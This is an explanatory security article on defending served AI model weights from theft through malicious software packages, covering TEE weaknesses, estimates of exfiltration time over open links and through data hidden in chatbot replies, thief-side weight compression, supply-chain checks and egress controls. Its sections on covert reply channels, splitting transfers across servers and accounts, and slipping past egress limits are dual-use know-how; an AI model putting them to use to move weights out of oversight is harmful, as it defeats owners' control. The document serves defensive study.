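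Physical attacks may be the more serious threat. According to its white paper, NVIDIA aims to stop basic ones, such as tapping the connection to the GPU or to the server's main memory, but treats sophisticated ones as out of scope. Two months after the paper's August 2025 update, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published TEE.fail, an attack that taps the main memory of current Intel and AMD servers with a device costing under $1,000. They recovered secret keys, including one used to sign attestation reports on Intel machines. With such a key, an attacker can make an unprotected computer look like a genuine TEE and request the weights from the owner's key service.

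The attacker who tampered with the tokenizer library only had to upload a package, whereas the TEE.fail attack requires someone to open the server and attach hardware to it.

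## How long does it take to send the weights out?

A malicious package that can read the weights still has to send them somewhere. On a server that can connect to any outside address, sending them might take less than an hour, even for a very large model. If data can leave only in replies to users, it could take from days to many years.

### An open connection

Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, use a model with 1.8 trillion parameters as their example, roughly calibrated to GPT-4. At 16 bits per parameter, its size is

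1.8 × 10¹² parameters × 16 bits = 2.88 × 10¹³ bits, or 3.6 terabytes.

At 10 gigabits a second, an ordinary speed for a data-centre server, sending it takes

2.88 × 10¹³ bits ÷ 10¹⁰ bits a second = 2,880 seconds, or 48 minutes.

Sending the weights at 1 gigabit a second would take 8 hours. A real transfer would be somewhat slower, because the server has other traffic and the receiving machine has to keep up.

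An attacker whose code runs on many servers could send the weights out much faster. Rinberg and colleagues give the example of 10,000 servers that each leak a different ten-thousandth of the weights, which would finish before anyone could intervene. Each server would have to send only 360 megabytes, although the servers would probably share the data centre's outgoing links. A malicious package suits this attack because it runs on every server that starts from an image containing it.

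Smaller models leave even less time to react. An 8-billion-parameter model takes about 13 seconds to send at 10 gigabits a second. Some companies that fine-tune a public model keep private only a small add-on file called a LoRA adapter. The post *text compression can help secure model weights* (2026) gives a typical adapter size of 10 to 200 megabytes, which would take less than a fifth of a second to send at that speed.

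Compressing the large model 32-fold would cut the transfer from 48 minutes to 90 seconds, but the compression would probably take longer than the time it saved.

### Hiding the weights in replies

Now suppose the owner blocks all outgoing traffic except replies to users, and checks that these look like normal replies. Brown and colleagues model an attacker who has already reached the decrypted weights on such a server. The attacker opens many accounts, hides pieces of the weights in the replies to those accounts, and puts the pieces together outside. The time this takes, in days, is

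T = (M × c) / (E × N × s)

- M is the size of the model in bits, here 2.88 × 10¹³.
- c is the compressed size as a fraction of the original. They use 1/32.
- E is the number of bits the service sends each user per day. Ten pages of text come to 240,000 bits.
- N is the number of accounts the attacker uses each day, at most 200,000.
- s is the share of each reply that can carry hidden data, at most 0.1.

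If p is the chance that the owner detects the attack on any given day, the chance of sending out the weights over T days undetected is (1 − p)ᵀ. The paper sets p at 0.001.

For text replies without compression, the attacker gets 240,000 × 200,000 × 0.1 = 4.8 × 10⁹ bits a day, so the theft takes 6,000 days, or more than 16 years. The table also gives the results for richer services, with the chance of success in brackets.

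| What each user receives per day | Uncompressed | Compressed 32-fold |
|---|---|---|
| 10 pages of text | 6,000 days (0.2%) | 188 days (83%) |
| The same, plus one image | 118 days (89%) | 3.7 days (99.6%) |
| The same, plus 30 minutes of audio | 5.9 days (99.4%) | 4.4 hours (almost certain) |

One image a day makes the theft about 50 times faster, because a 1.5-megabyte image contains 50 times as many bits as ten pages of text. Brown and colleagues also consider half an hour of video, which would cut the time needed to steal the compressed weights to about 7 minutes, but they call this a hypothetical future use.

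Many services generate images or speech on separate servers. Malicious code on the language model's server could use those files to reach the faster rates only if it could send enough data to the machines that produce them. Brown and colleagues acknowledge this and note that physically separating the machines would limit the attacker to roughly the text rate. The top row therefore applies to a malicious package in a vLLM server that produces only text.

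### How far can a thief compress the weights?

Operators compress weights too, but they need a model that still runs quickly. A thief can accept a cruder copy and repair some of the damage later with further training. Brown and colleagues tested this on two small open models from the Qwen family. They scored the repaired copies on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge where guessing scores about 25 per cent.

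| Model | Bits per parameter | Compression | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 16 (original) | None | 56.5 |
| | 2.03 | 8-fold | 55.5 |
| | 1.15 | 14-fold | 54.9 |
| | 0.58 | 28-fold | 48.4 |
| Qwen2-7B | 16 (original) | None | 70.5 |
| | 3.01 | 5-fold | 65.5 |
| | 2.26 | 7-fold | 61.2 |
| | 1.5 | 11-fold | 48.5 |

The result for the smaller model at 1.15 bits is impressive. It lost only 1.6 points, and the repair training can't explain this by itself, because the same training applied to random weights scored 25.6. Brown and colleagues call it 16-fold compression, but 16 ÷ 1.15 is about 14. The 16-fold figure goes back at least to the project's earlier workshop paper, by Brown and Mazeika, in *How Does LLM Compression Affect Weight Exfiltration Attacks?*

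The MMLU score also doesn't reflect all of the damage. Compression raised the model's average error in predicting ordinary web text from 3.28 to 3.69 on a logarithmic scale, which means the model typically gave the correct next token about a third less probability (e^(3.28 − 3.69) ≈ 0.66). A thief who wanted the model to write code or long documents might notice that more than the 1.6 points lost on MMLU.

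The larger model did much worse. At 1.5 bits it scored 48.5, below the uncompressed 1.5-billion-parameter model. However, Brown and colleagues gave it only 50 million tokens of repair training, compared with a billion for the smaller one, so a thief who trained it for longer might recover more. They suspect that larger models are easier to compress. The benchmark scores don't support this, but they don't rule it out either, because the training was so unequal.

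Their main evidence for it is a claim that Llama-3-70B might compress 160-fold, to 0.1 bits per parameter. This rests on the average squared difference between the original and compressed weights, and they did not run full evaluations of the compressed Llama models. A low error of this kind is weak evidence that a model still works. If the weights were independent and followed a bell curve, the best possible compression to *b* bits per parameter would leave

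squared error ÷ variance of the weights = 2^(−2b)

which at *b* = 0.1 is about 0.87. In other words, the compressed copy would be only slightly closer to the original than a file of zeros. Real weights have some structure, so the true figure could be lower. But the error also looks small if the weights themselves are small, as they tend to be in larger networks. Until someone tests a large model compressed this far, the 160-fold figure is a conjecture.

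The 32-fold compression behind the 188-day estimate is also untested on MMLU. It corresponds to 0.5 bits per parameter, slightly below the smallest version in the table, which lost 8 points. At 1.15 bits, the smallest size with a good score, the text-only theft takes about 431 days, still far less than 6,000, and succeeds 65 per cent of the time.

### How much data can a reply hide?

Brown and colleagues base the hidden share of 0.1 on earlier research that hid up to 5 bits in each word. Five bits per word is probably too much for replies that must look natural. Rinberg and colleagues point out that a reply can't carry more hidden data than its entropy, which measures how much freedom the model had in choosing the words. If the next word is nearly certain, the attacker can't use it to send data without making the reply look odd.

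Compression can be used to estimate that freedom, because predictable text compresses well. In *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) compressed real chatbot conversations to about 9 per cent of their original size. They counted each token in the original text as the number of bits needed to pick it from the whole vocabulary, roughly 15 for the model they used. The compressed text therefore takes about 1.4 bits per token, or 1.8 bits per word, well under half of what Brown and colleagues assume.

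At 1.8 bits per word, the theft takes 500 days instead of 188, and its chance of success falls to 61 per cent. If the attacker also uses the better-tested compression to 1.15 bits per parameter, the theft takes 1,150 days and succeeds about 32 per cent of the time. The attacker could shorten these times by writing prompts that ask for less predictable text. The estimate for images and audio is even less certain, because Brown and colleagues apply the same 0.1 to them "for simplicity" and say that the true share could be higher.

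### Does the risk of detection stay the same?

A detection risk of 0.1 per cent a day means the owner would take nearly three years, on average, to notice. Brown and colleagues call this value "highly situational" and offer no data for it. If the risk were 1 per cent a day, the chance of completing the 188-day theft would drop from 83 to 15 per cent, but the 3.7-day theft would still succeed 96 per cent of the time.

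They also keep the risk the same however much data the attacker takes, and list this among the model's limitations. As a result, using more accounts and hiding more in each reply always helps the attacker, which is unrealistic. Suppose instead that the daily risk is proportional to the amount stolen per day, so that p = k × E × N × s for some constant k. For small risks, the chance of success is then approximately

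(1 − p)ᵀ ≈ e^(−pT) = e^(−k × M × c)

The chance of success no longer depends on speed, because a faster theft is riskier each day but lasts proportionally fewer days. If k is set to match the original risk for text, adding images still cuts the compressed theft to 3.7 days, but the chance of success stays at about 83 per cent instead of rising to 99.6 per cent. Only compression still improves the chance of success, because it reduces the total amount of data that has to leave.

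In practice the risk probably rises faster than this once the hidden traffic becomes easy to notice, which favours a slow attacker. Over an open connection, though, an alarm makes little difference to the thief if the whole transfer finishes before anyone can respond.

### Accounts and partial copies

The limit of 200,000 accounts is a guess. Brown and colleagues assume that there are 100 million daily users and that the owner would easily notice if more than 0.2 per cent of them were working together. With 20,000 accounts, theft with compression takes 1,875 days, and the chance of success falls to 15 per cent.

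The formula depends only on the product E × N, so an attacker can use fewer accounts if each one requests more text. A business customer may legitimately request thousands of times more text than someone who reads ten pages a day. The attacker needs about a billion words a day in total, or 1.3 billion tokens. At RAND's upper figure of half a cent per thousand tokens, 188 days at that rate would cost roughly $1.25 million. A state could easily afford that, though a new customer with such a large bill would attract attention.

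The model also counts a theft as a complete failure if the owner stops it at 99 per cent. This is reasonable for most of the transfer, because an AI model with half its layers missing doesn't work. It's less convincing near the end, because the thief could try to retrain the missing part. Nobody seems to have measured how much that would cost for a large model. Counting near-complete thefts as failures may make the stated chances of success slightly too low.

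### Newer estimates

Estimates of text traffic have grown since the first version of this model. In February 2024, Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* suggested that all the text a leading model generates in its lifetime might be similar in size to its weights. The 2026 post on text compression estimates that OpenAI produces about 1 terabyte of text a day and that a leading model is also about 1 terabyte. The newer comparison counts text from all of the company's models, but the gap between the size of the weights and the output has still narrowed a lot. Limits on outgoing data, such as the one in the draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues, depend on the weights being much larger than the necessary output.

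On the post's figures, an attacker who could use every outgoing bit would need one day. This sounds alarming next to 6,000 days, but the two estimates are close to each other. Brown and colleagues' 100 million users receive 3 terabytes of text a day between them, so the 3.6-terabyte model would take 1.2 days if the attacker could use it all. Their attacker gets 0.2 per cent of the users and a tenth of each reply, which is 0.02 per cent of the total:

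1.2 days ÷ 0.0002 = 6,000 days

Nearly all of the difference comes from the share of traffic the attacker can use. An attacker who used all of it would have to replace every reply for a day, and one reader commented under the post that somebody would surely notice.

Another commenter used published token counts to estimate 1 to 10 terabytes of text per data centre per day, and the same range for the size of a model. Sending the weights out would then take between 0.1 and 10 days if all of the text carried them. An attacker who could use only 0.02 per cent of the text would need 500 to 50,000 days without compression, or 16 to 1,560 days with 32-fold compression. Even with the newer figures, the estimates still vary by a factor of 100, before counting any doubts about compression or the share of text that could carry hidden data.

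### Where a malicious package differs

Brown and colleagues don't specify how the attacker got into the server. A malicious package in the serving framework starts with the same access to the decrypted weights as their attacker. It can also alter replies before the server sends them, like the attacker that Rinberg and colleagues consider.

But a malicious package often doesn't need to send the weights out through the replies. The malware in LiteLLM sent stolen credentials straight to an outside address, and a package could send weights the same way from a server that allows such connections. For such a server, the better estimate is 48 minutes, not 188 days.

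If the weights can leave only through the server's replies, an attacker who relies on a malicious package is in some ways worse off than the attacker in the model. Whoever planted the package must be able to receive replies from that particular server. This is easy with a public service, but an outsider usually has no account on a system that a company runs only for its own staff. The package also has to compress the weights while the server is busy answering users. Brown and colleagues leave this compression out of their formula and note that the owner might detect it.

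The risk of detection also differs between the two routes. PyPI withdrew the malicious LiteLLM releases after about two and a half hours, which would have been long enough to send a 3.6-terabyte model over an open 10-gigabit connection but far too short to send it through the reply channel. Withdrawing a release doesn't remove it from servers that already have it, but their operators can learn from the withdrawal what to look for.

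Even if nobody notices the malicious package, the operator will probably rebuild the server image several times over 188 days, and any rebuild might replace the package with a clean version. The owner may also switch to a new model, and the attacker would then have to start again or settle for the old one. Rinberg and colleagues similarly note that when a theft takes months or years, the model may have lost its value by the time the thief has all of it.

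## Which checks keep malicious code out of the server image?

A malicious package can send the weights out of a server with an open connection before PyPI withdraws the release, so it is safer to keep such packages out of the server image.

Locking every package to the exact file the owner already uses takes little effort and would have protected existing users in all four cases: vLLM's Dockerfile flaw, the two LiteLLM attacks and the Xinference attack. But owners have to update eventually, and a lock doesn't protect them when they do. Most of the other checks make that update safer.

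### Locking packages to exact files

A lock file lists every package in the build, including transitive dependencies, with its version and the hashes of the approved files. The installer hashes each file *f* that it downloads and accepts it only if

H(f) ∈ L

where L is the set of hashes in the lock file. This proves that the file is the same one the engineer locked. It doesn't prove that the file was harmless in the first place.

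Pinning only a package's version is weaker than pinning its hash too. In the vLLM flaw, the attacker's package would have had the same version number as the real one, and only a hash check would have distinguished them. PyPI warns that pip freeze, a common command for recording installed versions, does not create a true lock file because it leaves out the hashes.

Many builds have no lock at all. From the March download figures, PyPI estimates that 40 to 50 per cent of LiteLLM installations simply took the newest version. If a team without a lock built its image once a day at a random time, its chance of building while the malicious releases were available was

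152 minutes ÷ 1,440 minutes ≈ 11 per cent.

For a team that built once a week, the chance was about 1.5 per cent.

Build tools and base images need locks too. JFrog's *Popular litellm Python package is the latest victim* describes how LiteLLM's pipeline installed the newest version of the Trivy scanner on every run without checking its hash, so it picked up the malicious release. PyPI advises projects to refer to outside pipeline components by commit hash instead of by tag.

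Container images have a similar identifier called a digest. After March, LiteLLM made its version tags on Docker Hub unchangeable (Park, 2026, *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격*). This stops an attacker from replacing an old image, but it doesn't protect against a release that is malicious from the start, as version 1.107.0 was. It also can't apply to a tag such as "latest", which has to point to a new image with every release.

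### A single private index

A company can run its own package index and restrict its builds to it. Dependency confusion then fails, because the installer never searches PyPI and an outsider can't upload to the private index. As a smaller fix, the uv installer can tie an individual package to one named index.

Whether a private index does more than this depends on how packages get into it. If engineers approve each file first, the index works much like a lock file for the whole company. But many companies set up their index to fetch any missing package from PyPI. Such an index would have delivered the malicious LiteLLM releases to the first build that requested the newest version, and might have kept a copy after PyPI withdrew them.

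### Waiting before using a new release

PyPI also recommends a "dependency cooldown", a setting that makes the installer ignore any release younger than a chosen age (three days in PyPI's example). The idea is that other people will probably have found any malware in a release by the time the installer accepts it, though an older release can still be malicious. The uv installer already had this setting in March 2026, and pip was due to get it in version 26.1.

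How well this works depends on how quickly someone finds the malicious code. The table gives the time from release to withdrawal or public warning for six cases. Telnyx is a communications library attacked in the same campaign as LiteLLM. XZ Utils is the Linux compression tool whose backdoor a Microsoft engineer discovered in 2024.

| Malicious release | Time until withdrawal or warning |
|---|---|
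| LiteLLM, October 2026 | 1 hour 43 minutes |
| LiteLLM, March 2026 | 2 hours 32 minutes |
| Telnyx, 2026 | 3 hours 42 minutes |
| Xinference, April 2026 | At most about 18 hours |
| torchtriton, December 2022 | About 5 days |
| XZ Utils, 2024 | 34 days |

The Xinference figure is the time between the malicious change to the source code, which OX Security (2026) dates to 04:08 UTC on 22 April, and 22:06, when OSV published its warning. The packages may have been online for a much shorter time.

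A three-day wait would have avoided the first four releases. It would have let in torchtriton starting on 28 December, two days before PyTorch learned of the attack, and it would have done almost nothing against XZ Utils. Six cases are too few for statistical conclusions, and they are biased towards quick discoveries because they exclude malicious releases that nobody has discovered yet.

If everyone waited three days before installing a new release, some malware would take longer to find, but probably not most of it. The common objection that waiting works only if somebody else doesn't wait is partly right. A developer's frozen computer exposed the March attack, and Satou (2026), in *TeamPCP strikes again*, writes that Xinference's maintainers withdrew the bad versions after users reported suspicious behaviour. But security companies examine new releases whether or not anyone installs them.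 One of them, Upwind, was the first to report the October release, and PyPI quarantined Telnyx automatically because of reports from researchers it trusts.

### Scanners and lists of contents

Some scanners compare the packages in an image with lists of known malware and known flaws. Others run a new package in an isolated environment and monitor its behaviour. Either kind can miss malicious code that it does not recognise, so a clean result does not prove that the code is safe.

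Behavioural scanning can be fast. OSV's *MAL-2026-2144* (2026) records that the automated OpenSSF Package Analysis project classed LiteLLM 1.82.8 as malicious because it ran commands associated with malware. The entry appeared at 11:15 UTC on 24 March, 36 minutes after the upload time that LiteLLM gives. The automated finding may not have been the first, because the entry draws on more than one source and OSV revised it two days later. The entry would have come too late for a build that ran at 11:00.

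A scanner is also one more program with access to the build. LiteLLM lost its publishing token through its own scanner in March, so an owner should run scanners where they can't access publishing tokens or other secrets.

A software bill of materials (SBOM) lists every component in an image, usually with versions. It doesn't block anything, and it would have listed the malicious LiteLLM as an ordinary package. It is useful after an attack is discovered, when the owner needs to know which servers to shut down. Without one, the search is slow. After the March attack, LiteLLM posted scripts that downloaded the logs of every recent build job in an organisation and searched them for the two bad version numbers. An SBOM misses copied code, such as the file that SGLang took from vLLM.

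### Signatures and build provenance

A signature on a package proves that someone with access to the signing key, or to the pipeline that uses it, approved that exact file. Build provenance also identifies the source and the build system. PyPI's version depends on Trusted Publishers, which gives a project's official pipeline a short-lived token for each release. The release can then carry a signed record of the pipeline that published it, and users can notice when a release lacks the usual record.

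In the March attack, the attackers uploaded the malicious packages directly with a stolen token, so a build that required a record from LiteLLM's pipeline would have rejected them. But LiteLLM adopted Trusted Publishers only after the attack, and its users had no such record to check at the time.

By October, LiteLLM had Trusted Publishers and signed images, but neither stopped the attack, because the malicious release came from the official pipeline.

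More detailed provenance might have helped. A complete record would have listed the attacker's repository as the source of the code, and a build that required the official repository would have rejected the package. This only works if the build system records every place it takes code from, because a record that listed only LiteLLM's release pipeline would have looked normal. The attacker must also be unable to change what the system records.

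LiteLLM replaced its signing key two days after the attack. On 15 November it announced "keyless" signing, in which the pipeline gets a temporary certificate for each release, so there is no stored key to steal. Keyless signing would not have changed the outcome in October, because the attacker used the pipeline and would have received a valid certificate.

### Three ways to check a program against its source

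The malicious code from October was not in LiteLLM's public source, so comparing the package with the source could have found it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic use the term "binary assurance" for evidence that a finished program matches the source code people have reviewed, and they describe three ways to get it.

The first check is a reproducible build. Two parties build the program separately from the same source and compare the results, which must match byte for byte. If one party's build system has added something, the hashes differ. Every step has to be reproducible, from compiling the program to building the container image and packaging it for the TEE. Pattern Labs and Anthropic mention Bazel, a build tool that can produce such images for Google's confidential computing service. Both parties also have to start from reviewed source code, not from the same packages on PyPI.

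If the build isn't reproducible, an analyst can compare the finished program with the source using tools such as BinDiff, which finds differences between compiled programs. This can be simpler for a package written mostly in Python, because much of it is readable text. LiteLLM checked its earlier releases this way after March and reported that all 20 PyPI packages on its list matched the corresponding source.

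The October package shows why such comparisons need judgement. Singh compared its source archive with LiteLLM's public code file by file. The archive matched a different version from the one its label pointed to, except for five edited files. Four of those edits also appeared in legitimate releases, so a strict comparison would have flagged clean packages too. The fifth edit added one line to a settings file, telling the build to include an extra folder. The source archive left that folder out, so the malicious code was visible only in the installable packages.

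The third way is to use a program that an outside organisation or an open-source project has already built and checked. This saves the most work, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that anyone who does this must make sure the checks are genuine and that others can verify them.

All three ways depend on the source being clean, and Xinference's was not. According to OX Security, an automated account called XprobeBot added the malicious code to the project's repository, so a reproducible build would have reproduced the malware. Only someone who read the change before building could have caught it.

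An audit covers only the version of the source code that the auditors read. Trail of Bits recently finished a security review of LiteLLM in a programme it runs with OpenAI, and LiteLLM expected to spend three to four weeks releasing the fixes. Reviews like this are good at finding honest mistakes, but they can't detect a malicious package that an attacker later builds from different code.

### How far can vLLM follow this advice?

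Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping third-party content in the image to a minimum by starting from an empty base image, adding only the libraries the program needs and removing unnecessary dependencies. They suggest auditing the dependencies that remain, and they also want the owner to vet the compiler, image builder and other build tools.

Removing a dependency is the only check on this list that also works against undiscovered malware. In May 2026, attackers published malicious versions of more than 170 JavaScript packages and two Python packages, including Mistral AI's official library. LiteLLM used its own code instead of that library to send requests to Mistral's service, so the attack didn't affect it.

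A vLLM operator can do some of this today. One who serves a single text model, for example, could drop several packages after testing.

An empty base image is much harder to use with vLLM, which needs Python, PyTorch and NVIDIA's libraries. The official image takes up many gigabytes. It also needs a compiler, because some GPU routines are compiled while the server is running. The optional package flashinfer-jit-cache supplies some of these routines precompiled. An operator who removes it has one fewer package to trust, but the server then compiles more of its code after the owner has measured the image.

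Compiled GPU code is also difficult to reproduce. Compilers can write timestamps, file paths or generated names into their output, so two builds of the same source may differ even if nobody has tampered with either. Engineers can remove these differences with effort, but they can't rebuild libraries for which NVIDIA publishes no source code, such as its main library for matrix arithmetic. An owner can lock those files by hash and confirm that NVIDIA supplied them, but has to trust NVIDIA that they contain no malicious code.

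Audits take a lot of work to keep current because vLLM aims to publish a new version about every two weeks, and its dependencies are released on their own schedules. An audit that takes two months would be several versions behind by the time it was finished. The owner of a single private model has an easier task than the vLLM project, because a server that already runs the model well needs few new features. That owner could audit one version thoroughly and then review only the changes needed for security fixes.

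A current vLLM server can have a complete lock file, a private index and a much shorter list of packages. Reproducibly building the Python parts and vLLM's own code looks feasible for a well-funded company. But checking that every binary in the image matches its source code isn't feasible as long as essential parts come only as compiled files.

### Public logs of approved images

Apple's Private Cloud Compute, the servers that run the larger models behind Apple's AI features, adds a public, append-only log of the measurement of every production image. Apple also publishes the images for researchers to inspect. A user's device sends its request only to a server whose attested measurement is in the log.

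A model owner could apply the same idea to the key for the weights. The key service would release it only if

the hardware's signature is valid, M ∈ A and M ∈ P

where M and A are again the server's measurement and the owner's approved list, and P is the public log. Somebody who secretly added a malicious image to the owner's list would then also have to publish its measurement. The log does not stop an owner from approving and publishing a bad image by mistake, but it preserves the evidence.

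Tinfoil, a company that uses vLLM to serve open models from TEEs, similarly puts a signed record of each server image's measurement in a public log run by the Sigstore project. Customers can check that the server is running the published image, but they would still have to examine its packages to learn whether any were malicious.

### The checks against the four cases

Each result in the table applies to an operator who already had only that check in place and built a new server image during the attack. The results for vLLM apply only if somebody had exploited the flaw, and those for LiteLLM only if the image included the package.

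| Check | vLLM's Dockerfile flaw | LiteLLM, March | Xinference, April | LiteLLM, October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lock file with hashes | Yes: the attacker's file has a different hash | Yes: the build keeps the old version | Yes: the build keeps the old version | Yes, if the lock covers images too |
| Three-day wait | Only if someone reported the package in time | Yes: PyPI withdrew it within hours | Yes: users reported it the same day | Yes on PyPI; the setting doesn't cover images |
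| Private index only | Yes: the build never searches PyPI | Only if people approve new files | Only if people approve new files | Only if people approve new files |
| Scanning | Depends on what the code did | Not for the earliest builds | Not reliably on the first day | Not for the earliest builds |
| SBOM | No: it only lists the package | No, but it finds affected servers | No, but it finds affected servers | No, but it finds affected servers |
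| Signature or provenance | Yes, if the build required FlashInfer's signature | Yes in principle, but LiteLLM had no such record yet | Probably not: the official source was malicious | No, unless the record named the true source |
| Rebuild from public source and compare | Yes, if it included FlashInfer's package | Yes: the public source was clean | No: the source contained the malware | Yes: the public source was clean |
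| Audit of the public source | No, though an audit of the Dockerfile could find the flaw | No: the malware was only in the package | Yes, if someone read the latest change | No: the malware was only in the package |
| Minimal image | Yes: the package was optional | Only if the server could do without LiteLLM | No: Xinference is the server | Only if the server could do without LiteLLM |
| Public log of images | No | No | No | No |

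Auditing the source could have caught the malicious code in the Xinference incident but not in the October one. Comparing the package with its source could have caught only the October code. An owner who wants to adopt new releases quickly therefore needs both checks. Locking dependency versions and waiting before adopting new releases cover both cases with far less work, so they are the sensible place to start.

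These checks are weaker against an attacker who wants one company's weights. Such an attacker could plant inconspicuous code in an obscure package, then wait for the three days to pass and for the owner to lock the new version. To defend against this, the owner has to rely mainly on using fewer packages and reading the code in the ones that remain.

### Security fixes that can't wait

The main argument against locking and waiting is that they also delay fixes. LiteLLM (2026) argues that AI agents have made this delay more dangerous, because an attacker can use a public fix to work out how to attack anyone who hasn't installed it. LiteLLM now gives some users fixes for the most severe vulnerabilities through a private registry before publishing them.

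The danger is real for software exposed to the internet. *Off Guard* (Shriki, 2026) describes a flaw that let outsiders open a session on LiteLLM gateways with a made-up credential, and a scan of roughly 3,000 public gateways, hundreds of which were exploitable. Installing updates promptly would not have fixed everything, since nearly one gateway in ten accepted a default master key or required no login.

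An owner can think of the total expected loss per year from a wait of *W* days as roughly

m × P(D > W) × L + f × W × r

- m is the number of malicious releases a year that the server would otherwise install.
- D is the number of days until somebody discovers one.
- L is the loss from installing one.
- f is the number of security fixes a year that have to wait.
- r is the expected loss for each day that a fix waits.

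The first term falls steeply over the first day or so, because most known malicious releases were discovered within hours. After that it falls slowly, while the second term keeps growing at a constant rate. Waiting a few days therefore gets most of the benefit. Waiting long enough to catch the XZ Utils backdoor would leave every known flaw unpatched for more than a month.

PyPI's guidance reduces *f* by letting security fixes skip the waiting period. It recommends that developers combine the wait with a tool that checks their dependencies for known flaws. Dependabot and Renovate, two services that propose updates automatically, skip the wait for security fixes by default. Developers can also override the wait by hand, and PyPI's example does this for one version of one package. This is much safer than turning the wait off, which would also let in every other new release.

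The automatic exception works only when someone has labelled the fix as a security fix. For example, a tool that relies on advisories would not have sped up the fix for vLLM's Dockerfile before the advisory appeared.

Events at LiteLLM in October show the risks of both delay and haste. On the 15th, *LiteLLM flaws allow full admin control and API-key theft* (Woollacott, 2026) reported advice to install a fix immediately. Six days later, the newest version was malware. A user who installed the fix on the 15th and locked that version would have avoided the attack, but one who responded by always taking the newest version could have been infected. LiteLLM's maintainers were also in a hurry, and Wang says they relaxed their approval rule partly because of bug fixes for older versions.

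An owner can set different waiting times for updates to different components. A gateway open to the internet needs fixes within hours. A model server that accepts requests only from that gateway has fewer possible attackers, so updates to its GPU libraries can usually wait several days while an engineer reads and tests them. The exception is a fix for a flaw that an ordinary prompt can trigger, because the gateway would pass that prompt on to the server. One such flaw let Xinference users run commands through a model's reply.

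## Which controls contain a malicious dependency that is already running?

A malicious package that gets past the image checks can end up running in a GPU worker that holds the decrypted weights. To steal them, it still has to get them off the machine, across the network and out of the data centre. The owner can make each step slower or easier to notice.

### Separating the part that holds the weights

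Privilege separation means splitting a program into parts and giving each part only the access it needs. A default vLLM server has little privilege separation, since all its processes share the same packages, files and network connection. The enclave design by Pattern Labs and Anthropic has much more. Its enclave has a single channel to the host, where programs fetch the encrypted weights, contact the key service and pass on requests and replies.

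A similar design for a text model could use three machines:

- The gateway faces the internet. It holds customers' accounts and access keys, but can't open the model's files.
- The front-end machine runs the web server, the tokenizer and the chat template. It turns questions into token numbers and turns the model's token numbers back into words.
- The weight machine runs the scheduler and the GPU workers. It receives token numbers and sampling settings from the front-end machine and returns token numbers. Once it has loaded the model, it has no other connection.

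vLLM has an option to skip the tokenizer and accept token numbers directly, so the operator wouldn't have to rewrite the framework. The link between the two machines can be narrow, because a token number fits in 4 bytes and a 500-token reply takes up only 2 kilobytes. The machines should exchange messages in a format that holds only data. If they used pickle, malicious code on the front-end machine could take over the weight machine, as in the ShadowMQ flaws.

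The operator also has to build a separate image for each machine, because a shared image would put every package back on the machine that holds the weights. That machine doesn't need FastAPI or OpenAI's client library. The Hugging Face library is harder to remove because vLLM's workers import it.

Network clients inside the enclave add risk. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that an attacker who controls the host could pose as a server and exploit a bug in the enclave's client for encrypted connections, address lookups or the key service. Running fewer of these clients in the enclave reduces the number of such bugs.

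Even after the split, the owner must trust the weight machine's operating system, the GPU driver, NVIDIA's libraries, PyTorch, GPU routines such as FlashInfer and vLLM's own engine. A malicious package among these can still read the weights, but it can't open a connection to the attacker. That restriction would have stopped malware like torchtriton's, which sent its data straight out.

The main drawback is the engineering work of maintaining two software images and moving features, such as downloading a user's picture from a web address, to the front-end machine. The separation also leaves one route out of the weight machine open, because that machine must return replies.

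### Connection allow-lists

An allow-list names the addresses that a machine may contact, and a firewall or proxy blocks the rest. A weight machine's list can be limited to the storage that holds the weights, the key service and the front-end machine. After startup, the weight machine needs to contact only the front-end machine. A list of exact addresses would have blocked the look-alike web address that the LiteLLM malware used in March, which might have fooled someone skimming a log.

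Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe how this works in Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, a kind of TEE. The file vsock-proxy.yaml lists the services the enclave may reach through a proxy on the host. They warn that the list might be too permissive, or might go out of date when the enclave program changes.

A permissive list can fail even if every entry looks reputable. If it allows a whole cloud storage service, it also allows storage that the attacker rents there. The same is true of any site where anyone can open an account and upload files. The owner therefore needs a second rule that limits the machine to the company's own storage.

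An outdated list of allowed addresses may still include a service that only an older version of the program used. If that service's domain name has expired, anyone can register it and receive the traffic. The list may also lack an address that the new version needs, in which case the server breaks and an engineer in a hurry may allow far more traffic than necessary. vLLM reports anonymous usage statistics to its developers by default, and an operator who sees the firewall blocking these reports should turn them off rather than add the address to the list.

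The list should also cover internal addresses. The October malware requested credentials from the cloud provider's metadata service, which a machine that holds model weights rarely needs after startup.

Where the owner enforces the list also matters, because a package running as root could change a firewall on its own server. In the Nitro design, the proxy runs outside the enclave, so a package inside can't edit the list. But an attacker who also controlled the host could bypass the proxy, so a second block at the edge of the network is worth having.

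Allow-lists require little beyond upkeep. They probably give the most protection for the effort of any control in this section, because they block the fastest route for stealing weights. However, they don't limit how much data goes to an approved address.

### Limits on outgoing data

An egress limit caps how much data can leave a server or data centre in a given time. In 2024, Redwood Research proposed using such limits to protect model weights, because weights are far larger than most secrets, such as emails or source code. With a low enough cap, an attacker couldn't upload the weights in any useful time.

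Suppose a weight machine generates 10,000 tokens a second. At 4 bytes per token, its honest output is 40 kilobytes a second. If the owner caps the connection at twice that rate, sending a 1-terabyte model takes

10¹² bytes ÷ 80,000 bytes a second = 1.25 × 10⁷ seconds, or about 145 days.

Over an open connection of 10 gigabits a second, it would take 13 minutes.

But if the package runs on 100 such machines and each sends a different hundredth of the model, the theft takes a day and a half. The owner therefore also needs a limit on the machines' combined output. That limit has to be high enough for all customers' traffic during busy hours, which leaves spare capacity at night. Rinberg and colleagues recommend that every outgoing message be a response to an incoming request, so that the package can't use this spare capacity unless someone outside keeps sending requests.

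Both the attacker and the model's owner can use compression. At 1.15 bits per parameter, the smallest size with a good test score, a trillion-parameter model shrinks to 144 gigabytes, and sending it out takes 21 days instead of 145. The owner can compress the replies before they reach the limit and then lower the limit, an idea Brown and colleagues credit to the same 2024 proposal. The best text compression needs a language model at both ends, so it adds computation and some delay.

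Anthropic announced in May 2025 that it had introduced preliminary egress limits as part of its AI Safety Level 3 protections. It expected that such limits would eventually make it very hard to steal the weights unnoticed, even for an attacker who had significantly compromised its systems. The announcement did not give the size of the limit. Anthropic has since contributed to research on checking the model's replies themselves.

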